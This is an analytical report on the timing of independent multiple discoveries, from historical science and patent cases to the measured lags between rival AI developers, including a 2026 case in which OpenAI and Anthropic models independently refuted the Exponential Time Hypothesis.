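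When a discovery has only one known discoverer, a rival may have stopped on hearing the news, or there may have been no rival. Suppose news of a discovery takes two years to get out. If every problem had a rival who would take another ten years on average, 18 per cent of discoveries would have a second independent discoverer. The figure would also be 18 per cent if only 21 per cent of problems had a rival, and those rivals would take another year on average. In the first case, removing the first discoverer would typically delay the result by years. In the second, it would delay about one discovery in five by about a year, and the rest until somebody took up the problem. Laboratory notebooks, grant applications and abandoned drafts could help to distinguish the two cases, because they sometimes record who was working on a problem when the news arrived.

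## Testing whether gaps shrank as communication sped up

If rivals stop when they hear that somebody has beaten them, faster news should have shortened the recorded gaps, because slow rivals now hear in time to give up. It should also have made multiples rarer, because fewer rivals finish before the news arrives.

Both effects could be large. A rival with a constant hazard rate might need another ten years on average. If the disclosure delay is ten years, the chance of a multiple is 63 per cent and the mean recorded gap is 4.2 years. If the delay is six months, the chance is 5 per cent and the mean gap is three months. The rival is equally slow in both cases, but someone who looked only at the gaps would think the field had become far more competitive.

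The second prediction applies only to news of the finished result. Faster news of a new instrument or a half-formed idea lets several teams start at about the same time, which shortens gaps and makes multiples more common. *The physicists philosophy of physics* gives new technology and gossip as reasons why several people reach the same idea at the same time. Better communication could therefore raise the number of multiples if rivals hear about new instruments and early ideas, or lower it if they hear about the finished result.

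### How long the news took

A disclosure delay is the time a discoverer keeps the result private plus the time the news takes to travel. The cases below cover different parts of this delay, so they are examples rather than averages for their periods.

| Channel | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Letter by sea | Wallace's essay on natural selection, from the Moluccas to Darwin in England, 1858 | Two to four months |
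| Printed book | Scheele's book on oxygen, from the printer to publication, 1775–77 | About 18 months |
| Telegraph and newspapers | X-rays, from Wilhelm Röntgen's first observation to the first newspaper report, 1895–96 | About two months |
| Journal reprint | De Vries's note on hybrids, from its presentation in Paris to its arrival at Correns's home, 1900 | 26 days |
| Modern journal | Protein structures, from deposit to release, 1999–2017 | Usually two to six months |
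| Preprint | Papers with two versions, from the first version to the final one | 1.84 years on average |

The telegraph carried news of X-rays around the world within days, but Röntgen had already spent seven weeks working alone before he submitted his paper. Scheele had made oxygen by the end of 1772, at least 21 months before he wrote to Lavoisier about it. The *Philosophical Transactions*, the first scientific journal in English, had existed since 1665, but a journal could not shorten the time a discoverer waited before submitting his findings.

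The preprint figure comes from Li and colleagues, who found 3,382 papers with both an early version, typically a preprint, and a later one. The figure measures how much sooner a rival could read the result, not how long the preprint took to appear. It is an average for papers with two versions, so it may not apply to papers in general.

Disclosure delays have not fallen steadily from century to century. Correns read De Vries's results within four weeks of their presentation. Today, most rivals wait longer than that to see a protein structure after its discoverers deposit it. A test of the hypothesis should therefore estimate the delay in each case, or at least in each field, instead of using the calendar year to measure how fast news travelled.

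### Brannigan and Wanner's test

*Multiple discoveries in science: A test of the communication theory*, one of Brannigan and Wanner's two 1983 papers on the subject, has the title closest to this question. They had earlier approached multiple discoveries through Mendel. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, lists their 1981 article with James White on the republication of Mendel's work in 1900.

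The dispute with Simonton over contagion was about how many people made each discovery. It doesn't settle whether gaps shrank, because the number of discoverers can stay the same while the time between their discoveries changes.

Simonton's summary of their work also gives no gaps by century. Anyone who finds such a figure credited to the 1983 papers should check it there before using it in an estimate, looking especially at where the cases came from, the year the collection ended, and whether early and late discoveries had the same amount of time to be made again. The last is the most important, because unequal time can make the gaps in a list shrink even if nothing about science has changed.

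### How censoring makes gaps appear to shrink

In a list compiled in 1922, the gap between the first and second discovery can be at most 22 years for something first discovered in 1900, but up to 222 years for something first discovered in 1700. The list is censored, meaning that long gaps after recent discoveries are missing because the second discovery had not happened by 1922.

Suppose the mean wait for a second discoverer was always 50 years, the hazard rate was constant, and nobody ever stopped work on hearing of the first discovery. A perfect list compiled in 1922 would then contain the following.

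| First discovery | Longest possible gap | Share discovered again by 1922 | Mean recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 222 years | 99% | 47 years |
| 1800 | 122 years | 91% | 38 years |
| 1850 | 72 years | 76% | 28 years |
| 1900 | 22 years | 36% | 10 years |

The mean gap falls by almost four-fifths and multiples become much rarer, although the true wait never changes. Faster news should produce the same two changes, so a list that shows both is not evidence for the hypothesis until someone corrects for censoring.

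Later lists also miss rediscoveries made after they end. According to Li and colleagues, Merton's cases end in 1950 and Simonton's in 1990. A list that ended in 1990 would have counted Herbert Simon's 1955 model as a singleton, because the first rediscovery in *Re-inventing Willis* dates from 1992.

Very long gaps are possible only for very old discoveries. Whitty mentions two theorems about surfaces and solids of revolution that historians have credited to Pappus of Alexandria, in the fourth century, and independently to Paul Guldin, in the seventeenth. No discovery made since the early Middle Ages has had time to match that gap of about 1,300 years.

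Applying the same maximum gap to every period would remove the false trend. With a 20-year maximum and a list compiled in 1922, the comparison would include only first discoveries made by 1902 and second discoveries made within 20 years of them. In the example above, every period would then have a rediscovery share of 33 per cent and a mean gap of 9.3 years.

The cutoff should be earlier than 1902, because historians also need time to notice a second discovery. A compiler working in New York in 1975 could easily have missed Levin's theorem of 1973, which few people in the West knew of until about 1978.

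A fixed maximum excludes the long gaps, so it can't show whether they became rarer. A researcher with a list of singletons could instead treat each one as a discovery that nobody had repeated by the end of the list, and then use standard methods for estimating survival times on all the cases. But if a singleton's rivals stopped when they heard the news, there would still be little evidence of how long they would have taken.

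### Applying the repair to the 1922 list

The mathematical entries in Ogburn and Thomas's list are convenient for this test because they fall into two groups about seventy years apart. In the early group, whose first discoveries date from 1530 to 1737, the gaps are 0, 0, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 16, 51, 55, 80, 107 and 147 years. In the late group, whose first discoveries date from 1806 to 1848, six gaps are zero and the others are 2, 3, 3, 15 and 18 years.

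Every discovery in the late group had more than 70 years to be repeated before 1922, so 70 years is a fair maximum gap for both groups. Comparing the groups again with a 20-year maximum shows how much the result depends on the longer gaps.

| Maximum gap | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 entries, mean 36.8 years, median 6 | 11 entries, mean 3.7 years, median 0 |
| 70 years | 10 entries, mean 14.4 years, median 5 | 11 entries, mean 3.7 years, median 0 |
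| 20 years | 8 entries, mean 4.8 years, median 4.5 | 11 entries, mean 3.7 years, median 0 |

With no maximum on the gaps counted, the mean gap seems to fall by 90 per cent. With a 70-year maximum it falls by about three-quarters, but two gaps of 51 and 55 years account for most of that fall, and the 55-year gap depends on doubtful names. With a 20-year maximum, the earlier and later means differ by only about a year.

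The medians still differ, because more than half of the late group has a gap of zero. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, since the list probably overrepresents same-year pairs.

Another check is to sort the entries by the date of the second discovery instead of the first. Censoring then no longer cuts off the recent long gaps, though the oldest second discoveries have fewer recorded predecessors. The mean gap is 10.3 years for the nine second discoveries before 1700 and 12.3 years for the twelve after 1800. The three in between have gaps of 51, 80 and 147 years. The trend is too sensitive to the choice of sorting date to be much use in a forecast.

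Censoring can't explain one pattern in the full list. All six gaps longer than 50 years began before 1740, although the list could have included one that began as late as 1871. Most of the list's discoveries were made between 1740 and 1871. Very long gaps may really have become rarer as journals spread, which the hypothesis predicts. Alternatively, Ogburn and Thomas, or the historians they used, may have doubted that anyone who repeated a result already in the journals had found it independently.

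The cases in *Re-inventing Willis* are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot described the branching process, a model of how family lines grow or die out, in 1845–47. Francis Galton and Henry Watson rediscovered it in 1873–75, and the statistician Ronald Fisher did so in 1922. By 1947 there had been at least five more rediscoveries. Journals were plentiful throughout, but the people who needed the model worked in different fields and didn't read the same ones.

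### Separating faster news from more researchers

Even a real fall in gaps would not show that faster news caused it. When more people work on each problem, the next one to solve it usually arrives sooner. Multiples should become more common if this explains the fall, but rarer if faster news does.

In the first row below, a field's remaining researchers would together take ten years on average to repeat a discovery, and they hear of it after five years. In the other rows, news travels five times faster, five times as many people work on the problem, or both.

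| Change | Chance of a multiple | Mean recorded gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.3 years |
| News five times faster | 10% | 0.5 years |
| Five times as many researchers per problem | 92% | 1.6 years |
| Both | 39% | 0.5 years |

Faster news and more researchers each shorten the gap, and so do the two together. But faster news makes multiples rarer, more researchers make them more common, and the two together leave the chance of a multiple unchanged. Faster news could therefore have had a large effect even if the rate of multiples stayed constant, so a historian needs both the rate and the gaps to tell the explanations apart.

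The relevant figure is the number of researchers on each problem, which is harder to find than the total. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, studied 49 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024 and noted that breakthroughs had not kept pace with the rapid growth in scientific labour and publications. This could mean that more people were working towards each breakthrough, in which case gaps should have shrunk even without faster communication. The extra researchers may instead have spread across many more minor problems, with no more rivals on each than before.

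The available rates of duplication don't show a clear trend. Hagstrom's 1966 survey and the protein archive for 1999–2017 gave similar rates, about 2.5 and 2.9 per cent. According to Clancy, 63 per cent of the academics in Hagstrom's survey had been anticipated at least once in their careers. Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for new technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 terms that lasted, 197 (5.6 per cent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible, because some of those papers shared an author.

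These figures don't show that duplication stayed level for fifty years, because they cover different lengths of time. The survey covers the length of a project, the technical terms a calendar year, and the protein rate usually a few months. Two papers that introduce the same word may also have little else in common. Asking Hagstrom's questions again in the same four fields (mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology) would give a much better comparison.

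### When communication changed abruptly

Sudden changes in communication avoid some of these problems, because the number of researchers has little time to change. Clancy describes three such cases.

The cleanest test is the American patent reform of 2000, because the inventors and their problems were much the same just before and just after it. Later conflicting applications fell by 5 to 15 per cent, which supports the prediction that faster news reduces duplication.

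Lück and colleagues counted conflicts, so their result does not show whether gaps became shorter. Publication at 18 months can stop a rival only after that point, so if the hypothesis is right, gaps longer than 18 months should have become less common, with no change in shorter ones. Researchers could check this directly using the filing dates in patent records.

The size of the fall suggests that early publication stopped only roughly a ninth to a third of the inventors it could have stopped, assuming that applications had previously stayed secret for three years and that rivals had a mean wait of ten years.

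The First World War slowed scientific communication between the two sides. If the war had mainly caused them to repeat each other's work, their papers should have stayed similar. To measure similarity, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the papers' titles into English, reduced the words to their stems and used a statistical method to group words that tend to appear together. They then compared each title with the five most similar titles from each side.

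Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as to other American papers. The two sides' papers grew less similar during the war. This divergence stopped when journals began to circulate again, but it did not fully reverse, and international conferences that included both sides remained rare for years.

This suggests that isolated groups tend to choose different problems, but comparing titles is a poor test of duplication. Suppose that the disclosure delay rose from three months to 15 and that a rival took ten years on average to make the same discovery. The chance of a multiple would rise almost fivefold, from 2.5 to 12 per cent, but 88 per cent of discoveries would still have no second discoverer. The average similarity of titles could therefore easily fall while duplication rose. Comparing titles also doesn't show how far apart in time any duplicates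 were. Measuring that would require matching individual results from the two sides and dating them.

War can also slow the research itself. In a study of European science and technology from 1500 to 1903, Simonton found lower output during balance-of-power and defensive wars fought within Europe, but no effect from imperial or civil wars. If the same was true after 1914, rivals on both sides would have taken longer to reach a result for reasons unrelated to the mail.

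The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) studied what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed. From the 1930s onwards, Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school in Moscow around his work on probability. His student Vladimir Arnold solved one of David Hilbert's problems and opened the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. After the isolation ended, the share of their citations that went to Soviet papers rose sharply.

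That rise suggests that Soviet mathematicians had results that Americans wanted but had not found themselves. Americans might have taken decades to discover those results independently. But Borjas and Doran compared the amount of work in each subfield, not the dates of matching theorems. Clancy adds that the total number of American papers, and citations to them, changed little after the collapse, so it isn't clear how much the lack of Soviet results had held American mathematics back.

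Some gaps across the same divide were short. Cook and Levin published two years apart, and Wikipedia lists Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin in the United States and Kolmogorov in Moscow as having independently developed, all in the 1960s, a way to measure complexity by the length of a computer program. Such cases show that two groups can make the same discovery close together in time without fast news between them, though they can't show how often one side was decades behind.

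### How long new products went without competitors

Economists have measured a much clearer decline in a related interval, the time a company that introduced a major new product had the market to itself. The figures usually quoted from Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort's *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001) are almost 33 years for products introduced around 1900 and 3.4 years for those introduced in 1967–86. These figures come from secondary sources and need checking against the article before they are used in an estimate.

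Censoring probably can't explain a fall that large. If the true mean had stayed at 33 years with a constant hazard rate, and the data had included only competitors who arrived within 15 years, the recorded mean would have been about seven years. A recorded mean of 3.4 years would require a cutoff of about seven years, which seems too short for most products in the later group.

But the competitors did not have to invent anything independently. They could buy the product and take it apart, hire people who had worked on it, license the patent or wait for it to expire. Agarwal and Gort therefore measured what this report calls a lag, not a gap. Entry also depends on whether the market is large enough for a second seller, so a company that could have copied a product within a year might have waited ten years until copying it was worth the expense.

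Faster news helps imitators start sooner, so it can shorten the time before a new product has a competitor. It also removes the slowest independent discoverers from the record, but it doesn't make the others any faster. The time that new products went without competitors could therefore have fallen tenfold even if independent inventors were as far apart in 1986 as in 1900.

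## Measuring how far apart rival AI developers are

Comparisons of AI developers usually measure how far one trails another, not the time between independent discoveries. Recent figures for the leading companies range from about two weeks to three and a half months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind closed models, which users can reach only through a service. Chinese developers have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. These figures come from general measures of ability, and on some other tests open-weight models are eight to ten months behind.

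### Choosing a threshold and subtracting dates

The usual method is to choose a level of capability, find the date when each developer first reached it, and subtract. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the calculation for an open-weight model as

lag = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had the same score or a higher one.

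The score normally comes from an index that combines many tests, because a single test soon becomes so easy that it no longer separates the best models. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the group's table, these three models each set a record on it.

| Model | Company | Release date | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 |
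| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 |

If the threshold is o1's score, OpenAI reached it first and Google followed 104 days later. No Google model can have beaten that score in between, because it would have set a new record. If the threshold is Gemini's score, Google reached it first and OpenAI followed 16 days later. The choice of threshold changes both the leader and the lag, even though the two scores are only two points apart on an index where the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

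The scores are also uncertain. Gemini's interval includes the scores of both o1 and o3, so Gemini may have barely matched o1 or been better than o3. If it was better than o3, OpenAI needed a later model to catch up, and the lag was longer than 16 days.

By the end of 2025, Google and OpenAI were too close to separate on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later, and Epoch AI scores it between 152 and 153. The difference of one or two points equals one or two months of progress at the usual rate, but it is well within the uncertainty.

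Anthropic has since taken the lead. In July 2026, its Claude Fable 5 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second on the Intelligence Index, a similar measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). When the lead changes hands like this, an average lag can be misleading unless it counts leads and lags with opposite signs. At the two thresholds above, OpenAI's average lead over Google is 44 days when calculated this way, but the average gap is 60 days when the order is ignored.

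### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

There are more estimates for open-weight models than for individual companies, and they vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

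| Follower | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | General index, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | General index, January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight (GLM-5.2 only) | Intelligence Index, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Open-weight | Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Open-weight | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
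| Open-weight (GLM-5.3) | Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese | General index, since 2023 | 7 months, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |

Open-weight models trail closed ones by less on public benchmarks than on private ones, so the shorter estimates of the lag may be too short. Developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or because the questions have spread across the web, and its score then rises by more than its ability. If open-weight developers benefit from this more than closed ones do, public benchmarks understate the lag. The difference may also arise because the private benchmarks cover skills at which open-weight models are weaker.

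Developers can also influence the result through their choice of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It was behind both on the Intelligence Index, an outside index that Moonshot did not run. Someone who relied on Moonshot's list could conclude that China had caught up with OpenAI.

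The test setup can have the same effect. Many models can be set to do more or less reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI's tables record the setting it used, such as high effort for OpenAI's o3-mini. If a tester runs one company's model at high effort and its rival's at medium, the rival may seem to reach a threshold months late only because its model did less reasoning. Both models should have the same tools and a similar computing budget.

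Even a well-designed test can't measure the lag at levels the follower has not yet reached. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that score. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the time open-weight models would take to match it was still unknown, so that lag was missing from the figures. This censoring, which also affects historical lists, makes the measured lag too short just after a leader makes a large jump.

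Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones in 2026, or eight points on the index. But at 14 points a year, a developer would need almost seven months to gain eight points. Tech Jack Solutions reports a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap, which at that rate is equivalent to between six and nine and a half months.

The two figures most likely differ because they measure different things. The four-month figure measures how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's abilities. The eight-point figure measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed model of the day. The best closed models may also have improved faster than 14 points a year in early 2026. Seven months seems the safer starting point for estimating how long today's leader will stay ahead.

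Between the two general estimates, the open-weight lag grew from three months to four, and from about seven points to eight. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening, and a one-point change is small compared with an interval four points wide. The cyber figures for August and October don't establish a trend either, because they come from different tests.

The Chinese and open-weight figures partly measure the same companies, since GLM and Kimi are both Chinese and open-weight, so one is not an independent check on the other. The seven-month Chinese average also goes back to 2023 and includes a lag of 14 months, whereas the four-month open-weight average covers only part of 2026. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that open-weight models are three months ahead of Chinese ones.

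A shorter lag in months may not mean that the follower has caught up at all. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. Assuming a later rate of 14 points a year, the lag of a follower that stayed eight points behind throughout would have fallen from about 13 months to seven. The size of this effect depends on the measure. Growth in the length of task that AI models can complete, which the research organisation METR tests, sped up by a smaller 40 per cent in October 2024. Anyone reporting a trend should give the lag in points as well as months.

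### Release dates and internal models

Nearly all these estimates use release dates, because the public can see them. A company may have had the model for months by then. The lag between the dates when two companies finished their models is

internal lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time from finishing a model to releasing it. If the public lag is four months, the leader waited three months and the follower waited one, the internal lag is six months. Tech Jack Solutions reports Epoch AI's view that closed developers have unreleased models and that the true lag may therefore exceed four months. This is reasonable, but only the difference between the two delays matters, and followers test their models before release too.

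Few companies publish internal dates, but in one case from October 2026 they are available for both sides.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a standard problem in computer science. Given a long list of conditions, each involving up to three on-off switches, the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies them all. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed *c* above zero, so that each added switch multiplies the work by a constant factor.

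AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that breaks this limit. The exponent in both papers grows in proportion to

*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)

which becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* increases. The speed-up has no practical use, because Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every setting only with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. But the two results are unusually easy to match. They refute the same hypothesis with the same bound, so there is little room to argue about whether they are the same discovery.

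| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model finds the algorithm | 16 October | 16 October | Less than a day, order unknown |
| The company releases the result | 26 October | 26 October, later than OpenAI | Hours |

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models write). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude, the company's AI model, to improve the presentation.

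The date for OpenAI is second-hand but well supported. Voss writes that both companies trace the discovery to 16 October, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) also dates OpenAI's algorithm to that day. Novaknown adds, citing the journal *Science*, that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 25 October, and counting back ten days gives 15 October, so the accounts agree to within a day.

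OpenAI made the result public on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic released its paper later, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a Computational Complexity post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. The online repository Hexagon lists Anthropic's posting there at 05:12 Universal Time on 27 October, which was 10:12 p.m. on the 26th in California, where both companies have their headquarters. Comparing the dates without checking the time zones would add a day to the gap.

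Neither model is likely to have had help from the other company's success. The two results came on the same day, so news of the first would have had to reach the second company within hours, and OpenAI had not yet produced a readable proof. Anthropic describes the results as independent and concurrent.

It is less clear what Anthropic knew during the next ten days. *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* shows that OpenAI told outside experts about its result before releasing it, so word could have spread. Anthropic certainly knew of OpenAI's result by the time it posted its paper on Hexagon, because the accompanying statement mentions it. The short time between the releases may show only how fast Anthropic reacted, much as Correns hurried into print when De Vries's paper arrived, so the gap to record is the one between the finds, which was less than a day.

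This gap is hard to generalise from because OpenAI kept its result private for only ten days, so the gap could not have been longer than that.

The fact that a second discovery happened within such a short window is more informative. Under the constant-rate model, a rival with a mean wait of a year has less than a 3 per cent chance of finishing within ten days of the leader. With a mean wait of 30 days, the chance is 28 per cent. So Anthropic was probably weeks behind at most on this problem.

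This still doesn't show how far apart the companies usually are. The case attracted attention partly because the dates coincided, and OpenAI announced two other results the same day, one on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and one in quantum physics. A fair estimate would require checking, for every result either company obtained, whether and when the other company's model obtained it too. It would also require the date when each company first gave its model the problem, because if nobody asked a model to solve 3-SAT in September, there would be no record that it could have done so then.

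Shared mathematics may have helped bring the two discoveries close together in time. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, several from 2024 or later. If one of the recent works supplied a missing step, both companies' models would have become able to find a proof at about the same time. The citations alone don't show whether this happened, but someone could check which steps the two proofs share and when each step was first published.

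After the proofs became public, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof by 28 October, within two days of the announcement. These simpler proofs are follow-up work, so they belong with the lags.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview may have given Anthropic a much longer lead. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but let only selected organisations use it, citing its skill at hacking. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them in practice.

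Being seven months ahead of trend is different from being seven months ahead of a rival. To calculate how far a model is ahead of trend, a researcher draws a line through the best earlier scores, finds the date when the line would reach the new model's score, and subtracts the actual date. For Mythos, the line would have reached that score in about November 2026. Rivals' models affect the result only if their scores are among the earlier ones used to draw the line.

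A rival could match Mythos well before or after November. The trend line follows the best model at each date, so a company that is usually two months behind the best would probably match Mythos about two months later, in January 2027. But a company that learns such a jump is possible may move staff and computing power to the problem and match it sooner.

It is unclear when a rival first matched Mythos. The closest evidence concerns open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, was at the level of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Counted from the report, that means mid-March to mid-April, which includes the weeks before Mythos was announced and the first days after. Counted from GLM-5.3's release, the period would be somewhat earlier. GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched only the models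 that Mythos overtook. A score on a general cyber index also doesn't show that a model is as good as Mythos at exploitation.

Settling the date would require running rivals' models on the same exploitation tests, with the same tools and computing budget. Until then, anyone recording the case should leave the second date blank, because the seven-month figure comes from a comparison with a trend and is not an observed lag.

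The lag also depends on the start date. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Counting from that launch instead of from April would shorten any lag by about two months. April is the better start date for comparing ability, though June is better for comparing what the public could use.

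### Why one developer follows another

Benchmark results alone do not show what caused a lag. The later developer may have worked alone, learned something from the leader, or received the same new tools as the leader. These causes start to have an effect at different times.

| Cause | What the later developer gains | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Independent work | Nothing from the leader | Before the leader finishes |
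| Published methods | A paper, code or a downloadable model | On publication |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Examples written by the rival's model | When the developer can use that model |
| Staff moves | Unpublished know-how | When someone changes jobs |
| Shared chips | More computing power, at about the same time as the leader | When the chips arrive |
| Knowledge that a thing is possible | A reason to keep trying, and perhaps a hint | At the first announcement or rumour |

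The gap between two AI developers is comparable to the gaps between past discoverers only if the developers worked independently. Two companies can buy the same chips and still work independently, because neither learns anything about the other's results. But the shared hardware can shorten the gap by letting both companies start a larger training run in the same few months.

Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes how a doctoral student at MIT and two University of California researchers proved the same result in July 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways. Even if neither side knew of the other's proof, they were less independent than Seki and Leibniz because they used the same model. Both might have taken much longer without it, so the short gap between their proofs is weak evidence that either would soon have succeeded by other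 means.

In the table's other causes, the follower gets something from the leader, and the leader can block some of these more easily than others. By keeping Mythos from the public, Anthropic made it hard for rivals to train on the model's outputs. But it also announced what Mythos could do, so rivals knew from April that such a model was possible. A company that told nobody about a new model would keep rivals from learning that too, although an employee could still take the know-how to a competitor. The lags between released models are therefore probably shorter than the lead a company would have if it kept its model secret.

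Publishing a proof reveals much more than publishing a benchmark score. O'Donnell and Kintali could read every step of the new argument and needed only days to simplify it. Someone who reads that a model scored 60 on an index learns that the score is achievable but still has to build a model that can reach it.

The time it takes to copy a rival's model can vary a lot. Meta released an open imitation of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022, about two years after OpenAI described it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones was smallest at about that time.

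Computing power may explain much of the present lag. Tech Jack Solutions says the difference in spending on it is the main structural reason that open-weight models are behind. This is plausible, but a benchmark score can't confirm it. Epoch AI's tables would allow a better test because they list the computing power used to train each model. If followers reach a given score later but with as much computing power as the leader used, they were probably waiting for chips or money. If they reach it with far less, better methods have made up for some of the shortage, but it would still be unclear whether they developed those methods themselves or learned them from the leader.

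## Estimating future AI lags from historical gaps

The second AI developer will probably reach a new level of ability about three months after the first, with an 80 per cent range from two weeks to a year. This forecast starts from a reference class, meaning past cases similar enough to AI to learn from. The remaining steps are to correct the time gaps between discoverers in those cases, adjust them for the number of rivals and what they share or copy, and compare the result with recent AI lags.

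### Choosing a reference class

| Reference class | Time from first to second | Main problem for an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific multiples | Median of 3 years in the 1922 list | The list leaves out rivals who stopped |
| Commercial inventions | 11 months between patent filings; 3.4 years before a new product had a competitor | Patent rules excluded long gaps, and competitors may have waited for the market to grow |
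| Strategic state projects | 1 month to 5 years | There are very few cases, mostly between the same two countries |

Cases of scientists independently making the same discovery are the most numerous but the least comparable to AI development, because scientists often stop working on a problem once someone else solves it, while AI companies usually keep going after a rival beats them. Several AI companies are also openly trying to build the same thing, whereas most scientific problems attract few rivals.

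Commercial inventions are a closer comparison to AI development, because a firm that comes second can still make money. But the 3.4-year figure for new products is second-hand and unconfirmed, in addition to the problems in the table.

Strategic state projects seem the best fit for AI development. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew roughly what the other was building, spent heavily on the same technologies and carried on after coming second. They also copied each other, as AI companies do.

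### Bostrom's table of technology races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the years in which ten countries acquired six technologies. He also estimates how many months the second country was behind the first. For all six technologies, those two countries were the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Bostrom's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
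| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

The mean lag is 26 months and the median is 20. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects.

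His figure for fission is right. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later.

For fusion, the years in the table don't match the gap. The first American test was on 1 November 1952, and a Soviet test followed nine months later, in August 1953. But that Soviet bomb got only part of its power from fusion, so Bostrom measures the gap to a test in November 1955, which makes it 36 months. The longer figure seems better, because the 1955 bomb had the same two-stage design as the American device. Using nine months would lower the median of the six gaps from 20 months to six and a half.

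The figure for the satellite gap is also correct, but it is a poor measure of ability. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and the United States launched Explorer 1 119 days later, on 31 January 1958. The US Army had flown a rocket in September 1956 that could probably have reached orbit with a working final stage, but the government had assigned the satellite launch to another project. The Army got permission only after Sputnik, so the gap mostly measures how fast the Americans reacted.

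The gap between the first Soviet and American human spaceflights depends on the definition of spaceflight. Alan Shepard flew 23 days after Yuri Gagarin, but Gagarin orbited the Earth and Shepard did not. An American first orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin.

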